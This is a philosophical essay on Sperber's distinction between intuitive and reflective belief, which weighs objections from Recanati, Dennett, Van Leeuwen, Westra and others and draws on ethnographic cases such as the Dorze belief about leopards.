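He denies that she has the intuitive belief that there are millions of suns in the universe, because she lacks the concept of a sun that she would need to store it. Yet she does believe it in the everyday sense, since she will say it herself and agree when others do. She also understands enough to conclude that there are many suns, so she isn't just repeating sounds, as she might with a Latin formula.

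Bob hears his Sunday school teacher say that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Unlike Lisa, he knows every word in the sentence, but he has only the vaguest idea of what it would mean for the three to be one. This suggests to Sperber that at least one of the words does not express its usual concept here. Bob intuitively believes that his teacher said this and that it must be true, whatever it means, but he cannot store the meaning itself because he does not know it.

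One can set the argument out like this:

1. A person can store R on its own in the data-base only if her own concepts are enough to represent R.
2. At any given time, her stock of concepts is limited.
3. She can nevertheless put an expression for something outside that stock in mental quotation marks, and embed it in a validating context that she does understand.
4. So V(R) can be in her data-base when R cannot.
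5. In some of these cases, such as Lisa's and Bob's, she believes R in the everyday sense.
6. So the storage claim is false, and some of what we call believing does not consist in having R in the data-base.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. An opponent might reject premise 5 and say that nobody really believes what she doesn't understand. Sperber replies that belief in the Trinity would then not count as belief, and neither would much of what anthropologists and historians of ideas study. He would not much mind a stricter use of the word if somebody showed that it was useful. His point is that people hold things true in at least two ways, whatever we call them. The serious problem is with premise 3. If Lisa can represent the teacher's claim with a quoted word, it is not clear why she doesn't already have an adequate concept.

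Lisa and Bob also differ in a way the argument doesn't cover. *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, a post on the Cognition and Culture site, which also hosts Sperber's 2010 essay, suggests that belief in partly opaque ideas covers two attitudes, one of which has "a dim (guiding) light at the end of the tunnel". Lisa fits that description well, because she can expect to find out what suns are, and her teacher can tell her if she asks. Bob has no such expectation, because his church calls the Trinity a mystery.

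### The empty cell

Lisa's and Bob's beliefs have what Sperber calls *semi-propositional* content. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* he explains that a content is propositional if the believer understands it well enough for ordinary purposes, and semi-propositional if she only half understands it, so that she has limited commitments about what it presupposes and implies. This is a distinction between contents. The one between intuitive and reflective belief is between attitudes, so in principle there are four combinations:

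| | Propositional content | Semi-propositional content |
|---|---|---|
| **Intuitive attitude** | Coal burns. | None, according to Sperber |
| **Reflective attitude** | The prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37. | Bill has a guardian angel. |

Understanding something well enough for ordinary purposes is a fairly low standard. Suppose a clock has stopped at 11:15, and a man happens to look at it at 11:15. He believes truly, and with good reason, that it is 11:15, but most philosophers deny that he *knows* it. Few people have considered such cases, and many would be unsure what to say. Sperber still counts their everyday beliefs about who knows what as propositional, because people use those beliefs sensibly when they decide whom to trust.

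Sperber argues that the top right-hand cell is empty because half-understood contents do not strike us as facts. We accept them for a reason, usually that someone with authority vouches for them. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch disputes this on the basis of his fieldwork in Madagascar. Sperber's position also has a problem that does not depend on the fieldwork. The argument from Lisa and Bob excludes from the cell only contents that the believer has no concepts to represent, but his definition of semi-propositional content covers much more.

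One of Sperber's own examples is Bill's belief that a budget deficit is bad. Bill knows little economics, but he may know that a government has a deficit when it spends more than it collects, and not know what follows from that. He would then have all the concepts he needs to store "a budget deficit is bad" as a plain fact, and he might vote on that basis for years without thinking about who told him. To keep Bill's belief out of the empty cell, Sperber has to return to the argument from good design, which he himself does not find compelling.

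### Concepts we can only use with effort

The bottom left-hand cell contains beliefs that people understand but, in Sperber's view, hold only reflectively. Most people who know what a prime factor is still need a laborious calculation to find that the prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37. A chess beginner can understand what checkmate is but has to try one move after another before she is satisfied that a king and two knights cannot force it. Sperber says that for these people "prime factor" and "checkmate" are *reflective concepts*. An explicit theory or set of rules introduces such a concept and specifies its meaning and the inferences it allows. The person makes those inferences by consciously applying the rules.

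*Intuitive concepts*, by contrast, are those that perception and spontaneous inference supply or use. You see a friend frown and at once believe that she is worried. If someone had told you instead, Sperber thinks you would take the content out of the report and store it, since the report gives you "experience by proxy". You might have formed the same belief yourself if you had been there, but nothing you could see would make you spontaneously believe that water is H2O. On his account, intuitive concepts can therefore occur in either kind of belief, but reflective concepts can occur only in reflective ones.

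The same concept may be reflective for one person and intuitive for another, such as a chess master who simply *sees* that a position is checkmate. A concept may also go from reflective to intuitive within one person's life. Children who have just learned about odd and even numbers have to think hard to tell whether 38 is even, whereas adults don't. In his 2010 essay, Sperber describes a child who hears for the first time that there are negative numbers, which don't fit what she took numbers to be. She accepts them on her teacher's authority, understands them after many exercises, and eventually treats them as plain fact. The reflective attitude lets her keep the idea while she is still learning how to use it. A concept can also go from intuitive to reflective, as when a pupil who has always used the concept of weight without thinking learns to separate it from mass, and for a while has to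 stop and think about both.

Psychologists disagree about how far this movement can go. On an extreme empiricist view, any concept can become intuitive with enough practice, as tying shoelaces does. On an extreme nativist view, people can have intuitive concepts only within an innate range. Sperber assumes the truth lies between the two and places himself nearer the nativist end, but says his argument doesn't depend on this. Even if every concept could become intuitive, each of us would still have some that hadn't yet become so at any given time.

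### Believing the same thing twice

The two kinds of belief differ in how the mind stores them, so someone can hold the same content in both ways at once. Sperber's example is Cosmas, a sixth-century monk who believed that the Earth was flat. Cosmas had travelled a great deal before he entered the monastery, and Sperber assumes that he planned and remembered his journeys with a flat Earth in mind, as most people did. He later wrote a *Christian Topography* that defended the flat Earth with quotations from Scripture and arguments such as the absurdity of people living on the other side. On Sperber's account, Cosmas held the same content both as a premise in decisions about where to go and as a thesis to defend against those who followed the Greeks in thinking that the Earth was a sphere.

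A person may also hold the same content reflectively in different ways at different times. A student first accepts a theorem because her teacher says it is one. When she later follows the proof, the proof becomes her validating context. Mathematicians went through a similar change with Fermat's conjecture, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in non-zero integers when n is greater than 2. Sperber notes that they held it more firmly than most empirical beliefs even before it was proved in 1994. At that point they believed roughly "It is a very well-supported conjecture that R", where R is the content of the conjecture. After the proof, they believed "It is a theorem that R". Their confidence in R had little room to rise, but they could now use R as a premise to prove new theorems, and the results they had already derived from it became theorems.

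The Fermat case is Sperber's best evidence that a well-understood belief can be reflective, since it separates reflective belief from both half-understanding and uncertainty. The mathematicians knew exactly what the conjecture meant and had hardly any doubt about it, yet they did not use it freely. An opponent can reply that they were following the rules about what may count as a premise in a proof. A mathematician might have stored the conjecture as plain fact and still obeyed those rules in print, as a judge may be sure that a defendant is guilty and still leave inadmissible evidence out of the judgment. To decide between these explanations, one would want to know how mathematicians treated the conjecture when they were not writing proofs, for example whether they ever looked for a counterexample.

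### Recanati's reply

Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, develops an account of half-understood words that he first gave in 1997, in a reply that directly follows Sperber's paper in *Mind & Language*. François Recanati is a French philosopher of language, and he and Sperber had been discussing the subject for years. In the 1997 reply he denied that what people like Lisa and Bob accept is semantically indeterminate, and he denied that they accept it with a special attitude. On his view they have plain belief, and what is special is a concept inside the belief. (He called ill-understood belief "quasi-belief". David Chalmers uses the same word for something else, a state that works like a belief in explaining behaviour, whether or not it is a real one.)

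Recanati's main example comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A doctor examines a woman and tells her, "You have arthritis." She goes home and tells her husband, "I have arthritis." In Recanati's version, she has no idea what arthritis is. Recanati thinks she still believes exactly what the doctor believes, that she has arthritis. He rejects the philosopher Keith Donnellan's suggestion that she believes only that she has some ailment *called* "arthritis".

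To explain how she can, he distinguishes between the *content* of an expression and its *character*. The content is what the expression contributes in a particular situation, and the character is the rule that determines the content from the situation. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking. The doctor's "you" and the patient's "I" have different rules, but both refer to the patient, so the doctor and the patient say the same thing about the same woman.

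Recanati proposes that people can build concepts with a similar rule. His *deferential operator* takes a public word *s* and a competent user *x* and yields a concept, written here as Def(*x*, *s*) because Sperber uses Recanati's letter, R, for the embedded content. The character of Def(doctor, "arthritis") is roughly "whatever the doctor means by 'arthritis'". Its content is what the doctor does mean, which is arthritis. The patient is therefore thinking about the disease itself, by way of the doctor's word.

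On this account, Lisa has the concept Def(teacher, "sun"), which has the same content as the teacher's concept, so she can represent the claim that there are millions of suns. Premise 3 of Sperber's argument is true, since she does quote the word, but step 4 no longer follows, because the quoted word gives her a concept that is enough for her to store R on its own. She takes the content out of its validating context as she would any other, with "sun" still in quotation marks.

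Donnellan's and Recanati's views give different results for a universe with very few suns and millions of moons, in which people call moons "suns". On Donnellan's view, Lisa's belief is about whatever people call "suns", so it would be true of that universe. Recanati takes her belief to be about suns, which would make it false there. This is also why he can say that Lisa and her teacher believe the same thing.

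The philosopher Andrew Woodfield accepted that the operator exists but thought it rare. It fits a diner who cannot read Czech and says he will have "kachna" for lunch, because he knows he does not know the word. But most people who half understand a word know something of its meaning and gradually learn more, whereas quotation marks are either there or not. Recanati conceded both points. In his revised account, learning a public word is enough to give someone a deferential concept, which is the word itself as used in thought. As she learns more, the concept becomes linked to others, such as the ability to recognise the thing when she sees it, and gradually merges with them. He admits he does not know how this merging works.

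The concession helps Recanati against Sperber, because it makes deferential concepts ordinary. Many people, including Hilary Putnam and Recanati, cannot tell an elm from a beech and have only a deferential concept of an elm. Suppose one such person has an elm in her garden and believes that she does. She waters it, sits under it and worries that it will fall on the shed. If beliefs with deferential concepts had to be reflective, her belief about the elm would be reflective too, even though she uses it as freely as her belief that she owns a shed.

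### What Lisa believes

Sperber's own description of Lisa contains the strongest point against him. He grants that she intuitively believes that the universe contains millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by "sun". This belief is about the universe, and it is in her data-base without being embedded in "the teacher said that". She can use it freely to conclude that the universe is large, or that our Sun may not be so special. If she says "There are millions of suns" at dinner, this belief is enough to explain why.

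If Recanati is right about content, the belief that Sperber grants her simply *is* the belief that there are millions of suns, and R has been in her data-base all along. Sperber could avoid this by insisting that the two beliefs have different contents, and some philosophers would support him. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, describe someone who hears a respected professor say that Molly Malone is extremely brilliant. He trusts the professor and repeats the sentence, but has no idea who Molly Malone is. They argue that he properly believes only something general, that there is exactly one woman called "Molly Malone" who is extremely brilliant. A friend of hers who hears him will credit him with a belief about that particular woman, and will be wrong. (They, too, use "quasi-belief", but in a sense of their own.)

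On this view, Lisa believes something general about whatever is called "suns", which is not what her teacher believes. This does little to support Sperber's argument, because her general belief is still an ordinary one. Whichever account of content we prefer, Lisa has an intuitive belief that explains what she says, so we don't need a second kind of attitude. She differs from her teacher in the concept she uses.

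Sperber could answer that the concept makes a difference to how she thinks. If she looks at a star, it will not occur to her, as it might to the teacher, that she is seeing one of the "suns". This is true and psychologically important, and it means that her belief has fewer uses than his. But someone who has just learned the word "oboe" and cannot recognise the sound of one is limited in the same way, and we would hardly conclude that this person holds beliefs about oboes with a different attitude.

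*Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns 2020) follows earlier work in separating *epistemic* from *semantic* deference, a distinction that helps to show what has gone wrong. Someone defers epistemically when she relies on another person's judgement about the facts, as a novice on a deer hunt may when she follows a silent hunter who has seen tracks. She defers semantically when she relies on others for what a word means. A patient may rely on her own doctor for the diagnosis, but she relies on medicine in general for the meaning of "arthritis". If her doctor turned out to have odd ideas about the disease, she would not accept that those were what she had meant by the word.

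In Lisa's case, "the teacher said that there are millions of 'suns'" gives her a reason to accept the claim and shows her where to look for the meaning of "suns". Other cases involve only one of these. With the train to Oxford, you relied on the employee for the time but understood every word. The owner of the elm can see for herself that it is leaning towards the shed, and relies on others only for the meaning of "elm". So half-understanding a word in a claim and holding the claim because of its source can each occur without the other.

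Bob's case is harder for Recanati to explain, because he holds that deference must end somewhere. If everyone who uses a word defers to someone else for its meaning, it has no content for any of them. Thuns discusses Woodfield's case of a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened" beings, though nobody, including the guru, understands the phrase. On Recanati's account, their concept has a character, "whatever the experts mean by 'alpha-enlightened'", but no content, because there are no experts. So there is nothing true or false for them to believe. Yet they may be fiercely committed to the doctrine, and Sperber can describe this commitment as a belief that a certain sentence is true, whatever it means.

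Whether the Trinity is like this depends on whether anybody understands it. Bob relies on his teacher, she relies on theologians, and they may tell her that it is beyond human understanding. A Christian could answer that God understands it, so the deference ends there. A sceptic will think the deference never ends and that Bob's sentence has no definite content in the respect that matters. Thuns goes further than the sceptic needs to. He thinks the rule that deference must end could be saved only by letting people defer to idealised future communities of speakers, and he would rather give up the rule as a thesis about meaning.

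### What is left for scientific beliefs

Sperber writes that once we have had to accept reflective belief to deal with half-understood ideas such as mysteries, we might as well see what else it explains. He names scientific beliefs as the best examples. Scientists understand their concepts well, but he thinks they can mostly use them only by thinking *about* them, and that the validating contexts of scientific beliefs are arguments and demonstrations instead of authorities.

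The case of Lisa does not support this extension. A chemist has all the concepts she needs to store "water is H2O" on its own, so the argument from missing concepts does not apply to her. Recanati's objection does not apply either, since she is not borrowing the concept from anyone. The extension is a claim about how scientists actually hold their beliefs, and it needs its own evidence.

The effort it took to reach a belief is poor evidence that the belief is reflective. Most people need several minutes to factorise 9139, but a builder who has done it once, and has 9139 tiles to lay in equal rows, can go straight to 37 rows of 247 without thinking about the calculation again. He uses the result as freely as he uses the fact that the tiles are blue. In a comment below his 2010 essay, Sperber says that people hold reflective beliefs with *ongoing* awareness of their reasons, and that many beliefs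 begin as reflective and become intuitive. Another commenter, José-Luis Guijarro, says that he takes an innate language organ for granted as fact among fellow followers of Chomsky, but treats it as a hypothesis he has to defend when talking to an opponent. He offers this as his understanding of Sperber's distinction, and Sperber thanks him without correcting it. If that is right, "reflective" often describes how a scientist is using a belief on a given occasion, and the same belief may be reflective in a seminar but intuitive during an experiment.

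A better test is whether the person keeps the belief after losing the reason for it. Moya and Grimaltos call a reason *essential* if the person would immediately give up the belief on losing it. Suppose a doctor holds Sperber's example of a scientific belief, that a glass of wine a day is good for the heart, and then learns that the studies behind it were badly flawed. If she stops saying it and stops advising her patients by it, her belief depended on its grounds, as a reflective belief should. However, a careful thinker might revise a plain belief just as quickly. If she publicly rejects the claim but still recommends a daily glass to patients, she had probably also stored it as a plain fact.

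## Other ways of dividing belief, and the case for leaving it whole

The doctor who rejects the claim about wine but still recommends a daily glass is hard to describe if "believes" names one thing. Some philosophers, like Sperber, have divided belief to deal with people like her, but they draw the line in different places and so classify some of his cases differently. Others think one kind of belief is enough.

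### Sentences and policies

Daniel Dennett distinguished belief from opinion in "How to Change Your Mind" (1978), following a suggestion by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. For Dennett, dogs and people both have beliefs, which explain what they do, but only creatures with language have *opinions*. To have an opinion is to commit oneself to the truth of a sentence, rather like betting on it. A man may argue well for his opinion that flying is safer than driving, yet show that he believes otherwise by driving nine hours to avoid a flight.

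Bob's commitment to "the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one" is both an opinion and a reflective belief, but the two can occur separately. Suppose a skater sees an experienced friend stop at the edge of a frozen pond. She realises that he thinks the ice is thin, trusts his judgement, and stays on the bank. Neither has put anything into words, so on Dennett's account she has a belief but no opinion. On Sperber's definition she reflectively believes that the ice is thin, because she has a belief about what a reliable person thinks. If Mary considers the sentence "The library closes at five" and endorses it as obvious, she has an opinion, but she may hold it without any further belief that validates it.

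L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished belief, which we cannot adopt at will, from *acceptance*, which we can adopt for a purpose. He took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance to be a policy of using something as a premise. A barrister who feels sure that her client is guilty may accept that he is innocent and build the defence on that premise. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, notes that philosophers disagree about how long acceptance lasts. Cohen and Michael Bratman connect it with particular occasions of planning or deciding, while Keith Lehrer takes it to be a fairly stable attitude that responds to evidence.

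The barrister has no reflective belief in her client's innocence, because nothing in her data-base implies that he is innocent. Sperber would say she has another reflective attitude, a supposition. Mary never decided to adopt a policy about truffles. She picked up the idea that everybody knows they are expensive, which is enough for a reflective belief.

Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004) is closer to Sperber in structure, because the upper of its two levels depends on the lower. At the basic level, beliefs are unconscious, come in degrees and do not require language. At the upper level, a person believes something by having a policy of using it as a premise in conscious reasoning, and she keeps to the policy because of basic beliefs and desires about how to reason. Suppose a woman whose car has broken down three times this month decides to treat it as unreliable and allows an extra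 hour for every journey. Her belief that the car is unreliable is upper-level for Frankish but probably intuitive for Sperber, since she saw the breakdowns herself, applies the conclusion wherever it is relevant, and needs nothing further to support it.

### Beliefs that show who one is

In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen distinguishes *religious credence* from *factual belief*. He considers a geologist who professes in church that the Earth is only a few thousand years old but ignores the idea in the laboratory and in the field. Van Leeuwen argues that ignoring it would be strange if the geologist believed it the way he believes his geology, because he should then expect it to lead to a scientific breakthrough. He calls the geologist's attitude religious credence. It is reverential, helps make him the person he is, and guides him mainly in religious settings. Factual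 belief is the matter-of-fact attitude he has to the idea that his cat is alive.

Van Leeuwen quotes an earlier passage of Sperber's in support, but their two distinctions classify some beliefs differently. Mary's belief about truffles is reflective, but Van Leeuwen would not call it a credence, because no one's identity depends on it. A woman might also find it obvious that God is watching her, with no thought of who told her so, yet let the belief affect her conduct only on Sundays. Van Leeuwen would call this a credence, but Sperber could not identify a validating context that would make it reflective.

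*Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* (Westra, 2023) is mainly about the social side of such beliefs. Westra compares Sally, who puts a marble in her basket and goes out, with George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory. While Sally is out, Anne moves the marble to a box, and when Sally returns, she looks in the basket. If she had gone straight to the box, we would conclude that we had been wrong about what she believed. George told an interviewer in 2021, when Joe Biden was president, that Donald Trump had never left office and was running the military, but he would not blame Trump for what had happened in Afghanistan. Westra expects that George's fellow believers would have accused him of disloyalty if he had admitted that Trump was not running the government.

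Westra concludes that people have two *concepts* of belief. They use an epistemic concept to work out what someone takes to be true and what she will do, and a symbolic concept to keep track of her loyalties and hold her to them. This leaves open whether George's state of mind differs in kind from Sally's. The same belief can also acquire a symbolic role. Westra observes that who won more votes in an American election used to be a plain matter of fact, but after 2020 became a test of loyalty within the Republican Party. A Republican who followed the count and took it as fact that Biden had won would have an intuitive belief in Sperber's sense, regardless of how her neighbours saw it.

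| Division | What marks the second kind | Does it need metarepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett: belief and opinion | Language: commitment to a sentence | Probably, since the person judges a sentence true |
| Cohen: belief and acceptance | A voluntary policy of using something as a premise | Not by definition |
| Frankish: basic and upper-level belief | A policy for conscious reasoning | Yes, beliefs about one's own premises |
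| Van Leeuwen: factual belief and religious credence | Reverence and group identity | No |
| Westra: epistemic and symbolic belief | Group identity, which others enforce | Not in the believer, only in those who attribute the belief |
| Sperber: intuitive and reflective belief | Embedding in a belief that vouches for the content | Yes, by definition |

Dennett's distinction is the most serious rival to Sperber's for the half-understood cases. Lisa has certainly committed herself to a sentence, though she has adopted no policy about suns and belongs to no group defined by a belief about them. Dennett can describe her without any claim about how her mind stores things. Sperber's account, unlike Dennett's, explains why she draws so few conclusions from the sentence, but it loses that advantage if Recanati is right that her unusual concept explains this by itself.

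### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists of reasoning also use "intuitive" and "reflective", but to describe ways of thinking. Their *dual-process theories* contrast quick, automatic processes, called Type 1 or System 1, with slower, more deliberate ones, called Type 2 or System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013) define Type 2 more carefully, as processing that supports hypothetical thinking and places a heavy load on working memory, the small short-term store that holds a phone number while we dial it. Like speed, these are features of a process, whereas Sperber's distinction is about the state a person is in once the process is over.

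A slow process can produce an intuitive belief. A caretaker spends ten minutes counting the chairs in a hall and arrives at 212. He then orders programmes and plans the seating for that number without thinking about the count. A fast process can also produce a reflective belief. A tourist hears her guide say that the castle is Carolingian, and understands at once and without effort that he said this. She trusts him and repeats it to her husband, although she has no idea what "Carolingian" means.

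The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier wrote *Intuitive and Reflective Inferences* with Sperber (Mercier and Sperber 2009). They object that dual-process theorists list several contrasts, such as slow and fast or automatic and controlled, when they need one principled distinction. Mercier and Sperber instead distinguish *intuitive inference* from *reflective inference*, or reasoning proper. They suppose that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, some of which deal with representations of representations. Reflective inference relies on these, and its main function, they argue, is to produce and evaluate arguments when people communicate.

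*Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory* explains that a reasoner represents whether a given premise is a good reason to accept a given conclusion. This links reasoning to reflective belief, because "there is a good argument that R" can serve as a validating context for R. But a student who accepts a theorem on her teacher's word has a reflective belief without having assessed an argument for the theorem. Someone else may follow an argument carefully, store the conclusion as fact and forget how he reached it.

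Reflective inference is not simply System 2 either. According to *Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory*, System 2 includes much besides reasoning, such as planning. Reasoning also has many traits that psychologists usually attribute to System 1. For example, if someone says, "He can't have come by train, there's a strike," you may see immediately that this is a good reason.

Later writers often conflate the two distinctions. In the 2022 Cambridge volume that reprints Sperber's paper, the next chapter is *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs in a Modern World*. It cites him, but it relates the two types of belief to fast, almost automatic thinking and slower, more deliberative thinking, and asks when the fast sort does better. Sperber made this confusion easier. In the 1997 paper, he calls the output of perception and unconscious inference intuitive "in a standard psychological sense",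 which describes where beliefs come from. He also claims that inferences from non-intuitive beliefs are mostly conscious and deliberate. These may be reasonable generalisations about how process and storage correlate, but the caretaker and the tourist are exceptions.

In *Fast lemons and intuitive beliefs*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy (2011) observes that nearly everyone asked whether a lemon is fast or slow answers "fast" at once and without any reason. They also say that a violin sounds brighter than a trombone. Deroy argues that these are intuitive beliefs with indeterminate content, since it is unclear what would make it true that lemons are fast. If so, they belong in the cell of Sperber's table that he says is empty.

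In a comment below the post, Olivier Morin replies that people understand such intuitions well enough for ordinary purposes, such as naming a yoghurt. Paulo Sousa doubts that people hold the belief at all, because "fast" may only be the better of the two answers offered. Deroy responds that people give the same answers consistently over time, so they are unlikely to be just guessing. But whether people freely use the belief as a premise is a stricter test than consistency. People answer quickly and reliably, but nobody expects a lemon to roll down a slope faster than an orange because lemons are fast, so their answers don't show that "lemons are fast" is in the data-base.

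### One kind of belief with different contents, strengths and access

Thompson argues against adding new belief-like states to psychology, specifically Tamar Gendler's *alief*. Gendler uses alief to explain cases like that of a hiker who stands on a sturdy transparent platform over the Grand Canyon and trembles, though he sincerely says he is not afraid. Gendler attributes the trembling to a second state, an automatic and habitual response that does not change when the person gets new evidence. Thompson objects that the features said to distinguish alief are matters of degree, and that the same reasoning would justify adding another state for every puzzle. He mockingly proposes "celiefs" for young children and "deliefs" for people with delusions.

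Thompson asks anyone who proposes a new state to do three things:

- distinguish it from the states psychologists already recognise;
- explain why the closest of these will not do;
- show that what we gain is worth the extra complication.

Besides beliefs, his own scheme includes opinions and acts of acceptance, which he calls *superdoxastic*. It also includes states too isolated to count as beliefs, such as those the visual system uses to work out depth. Following Stephen Stich, he calls these *subdoxastic*. But he thinks a conflict between someone's sincere judgement and one of her standing beliefs is not by itself a reason to add to this list.

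In *The science of belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2020) defend belief as a single subject for psychology, arguing that research supports robust generalisations about how people form, store and change their beliefs. A later version, *The Science of Belief* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022), opens with a list that includes beliefs about where our dates are headed alongside the belief that God is a very powerful otter. If the same generalisations cover both, their difference in subject matter is no reason to divide the category.

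Someone who thinks belief is a single kind might explain the case of the woman under the bare tree as follows. The *content* of her belief about the leaves bears on rakes and slippery paths, whereas the doctrine of the Trinity implies almost nothing about what to do in a garden. She may also hold the two beliefs with different *strength*. Her *access* to them differs too, because the leaves are in front of her and the Trinity seldom comes to mind outside church. We can therefore predict that she will reason a lot from her belief about the leaves and little from her belief in the Trinity, without supposing that she has two kinds of attitude.

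Westra describes how Eric Mandelbaum and his colleagues could explain George in this way too, though he may seem a harder case. On their view, people accept claims automatically when they encounter them and need effort to reject them. They store what they accept in separate fragments, so contradictory beliefs can coexist. They revise most of their beliefs in line with evidence but protect those they identify with. George could therefore believe that Trump was president in the same sense that Sally believed her marble was in the basket.

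*Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes experimental support for automatic acceptance. People read a fictional police report containing details labelled as false, while a second task kept them busy. The false details still affected the prison sentences they recommended. This is awkward for Sperber, since the label "false" is the kind of context that should have insulated the details from the rest of the readers' thinking. But the readers understood these simple claims, so the experiment does not show that people can store as fact a claim they lack the concepts to represent.

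Philosophers disagree about how far access can explain religious behaviour. Neil Levy compares a believer who does not act on her religion with a physicist who does not use *d* = ½*gt*² to judge when a ball will land. He thinks both ideas are hard to process, so they have little effect at the moment of action. Van Leeuwen answers that "God is watching" is easy to understand, and that popular religious ideas spread partly because they fit our ordinary ways of thinking about persons. This is a good reply to the comparison with physics, but even an easy idea can fail to come to mind when it is needed.

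Van Leeuwen's own evidence leaves room for this simpler explanation. In a study of Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco, everyone who responded while the call to prayer was audible chose the most charitable option in a giving game, compared with fewer than half of those who responded in the following 20 minutes. He takes such results as a sign of an attitude that depends on its setting. But many drivers slow down for a speed camera and are speeding again a mile later, and we don't conclude that they hold their beliefs about speeding fines in a special way.

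Reminders cannot explain every case. Before the 2016 American election, millions of people believed a false theory that Democrats were running a child-abuse ring in the basement of a Washington restaurant. Westra notes that one man arrived with a rifle to free the children, while most believers only passed the theory on and left the restaurant bad reviews. They had the theory in mind as they wrote the reviews, and it called for much more than a review. Someone who thinks there is only one kind of belief can appeal instead to strength of belief and reply that they were not really sure. Westra reports that people's confidence in controversial claims varies over time much more than their confidence in ordinary ones, which gives this reply some support.

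Fermat's conjecture is difficult to treat in the same way. To explain why mathematicians held back from using it before 1994, the defender has to add the rules of proof to content, strength and access. This is plausible, but each addition makes her account less simple than it first appeared. Mandelbaum's two ways of updating raise a similar problem. If belief is a single kind because the same laws govern all beliefs, then giving the beliefs we identify with their own laws comes close to admitting a second kind. His best answer is probably that a belief can move from one set of laws to the other and remain the same belief, as a belief about an election result may when it becomes a test of loyalty.

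### Whether reflective beliefs are a kind

Sperber can answer Thompson's objection about multiplying kinds by saying that he has added no basic ones. On his account, only the data-base is basic, and reflective beliefs are a loose family that people derive from it by representing representations. People need no new mental equipment to do this, just as they need no new grammar for each new English sentence. The objection is more of a problem for Van Leeuwen, because he treats religious credence as a separate attitude that people take directly to a content.

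This answer invites an objection. If the woman's belief in the Trinity consists in a plain belief that the church is reliable and teaches the doctrine, an opponent can ask why we need to mention anything except that plain belief. Sperber must reply that "she believes that the church teaches it" leaves out something everyday speakers rightly report, namely that she holds the doctrine true and will assert it herself.

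The variety among reflective beliefs also makes "two kinds" too strong a description of the thesis. Sperber wrote in 1997 that beliefs belong to "different natural types". What a chemist learns about one piece of nephrite will usually hold for the next. A psychologist who studied how a mathematician believes a proved theorem would learn much less about how Bob believes in the Trinity. Both beliefs depend on another belief that supports them, but the mathematician can check the proof line by line and build on the result, while Bob can do little except repeat the doctrine and defend his teacher.

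Elsewhere in the paper Sperber claims, more modestly, that there are at least two "manners of holding true". This is close to the pluralism of *The Puzzle of Belief* (Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo 2023), which proposes that there are importantly different ways of believing. It is also compatible with much of what Porot and Mandelbaum say, because the belief that supports R is an ordinary belief and can obey all their generalisations. Westra reads Sperber as wanting to split belief rather than keep it whole, but does not find this completely clear. His uncertainty is reasonable, since Sperber recognises one basic kind of stored belief and two ways a person can count as believing something.

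On this more modest version, it is fairly easy to show that someone has a reflective belief, but harder to show that she has not also stored the content as plain fact.

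## What fieldwork shows about half-understood beliefs

Anthropologists face this difficulty whenever someone they know to be sensible tells them something that seems absurd. In "Apparently Irrational Beliefs", Sperber grants that some of these statements have simple explanations. People who think the Earth is flat may just be drawing the wrong conclusion from poor evidence. Other statements are figures of speech. Bororo men in central Brazil say they are red macaws, which scholars long took as a sign of a primitive mind. Christopher Crocker then found during fieldwork that Bororo women keep red macaws as pets, and that the men depend on women in important ways too. He concluded that the men were being ironic about their position.

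Neither explanation covers every case. The Fataleka of the Solomon Islands told the anthropologist Remo Guidieri that the Earth is the fifth of nine layers, that flutes are in the fourth and crocodiles in the seventh, and that the eighth is empty. They did not explain how the layers were related. It is hard to see what observation anyone could have misinterpreted to arrive at this belief.

### The dragon and the leopards

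In August 1969, Sperber was living among the Dorze, in southern Ethiopia, when an old man called Filate came to see him in great excitement. Filate wanted him to kill an animal that was golden all over, with a heart of gold and a single horn on the nape of its neck. It lived at most two days' walk away. Sperber liked and respected Filate, who was neither senile nor a drinker. Filate promised to come back with someone who had seen the animal, but he did not return.

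Sperber admits he is guessing at the explanation. A trader may have told Filate the story on a market day. Filate's neighbours might have gone to look if he had seen a stray warthog himself, but they would have laughed at him for reporting a dragon he had only heard about. He went to the foreigner instead because foreigners hunted big game. On this account, Filate was repeating a story that reportedly came from people who knew better, and he believed it on their word.

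Filate's actions don't settle whether he believed the story intuitively or reflectively. He had called on Sperber three times before he found him in, which suggests that he took the animal seriously. He may have failed to return because he had never really counted on the story, or because his witness had let him down. His belief does not look half-understood. A golden animal with one horn is easy to picture, and a search of the right place could have shown that it wasn't there. If Filate held the belief reflectively, it was closer to Mary's belief about truffles than to Bob's belief in the Trinity, but he may simply have believed a false report.

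Sperber's own behaviour shows how little one can conclude about a person's beliefs from a conversation. He knew that there were no dragons, but anyone who overheard him talking to Filate could have concluded that he believed in them. He told Filate that he had no gun. When Filate asked whether he couldn't get one, Sperber thought of a French vet in a nearby town who might help, then objected that foreigners were good at killing dragons but not at tracking them. He left this part of the conversation out of his diary.

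The Dorze belief about leopards is a better test because it bears on a practical decision. In *Rethinking Symbolism*, Sperber reports that the Dorze consider the leopard a Christian animal that keeps the fasts of the Ethiopian church. Yet they guarded their livestock as carefully on Wednesdays and Fridays, which are fast days, as on any other day. Sperber denies that they suspected some leopards of being bad Christians. They believed both that leopards fast and that leopards are always dangerous.

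The Dorze treated their ordinary knowledge of animals differently from their belief about the leopard's religion, which did not affect how they looked after their animals on a Friday. Sperber (1996), in *Why are perfect animals, hybrids, and monsters food for symbolic thought?*, explains that they meet only one species of snake in the highlands, which they call *shosh*. When they go down to the Rift Valley, where there are many species, they learn to recognise several, borrow names for them from other languages, and use *shosh* both for snakes in general and for the one they know from home. They adjust what they already know about snakes to fit what they find there.

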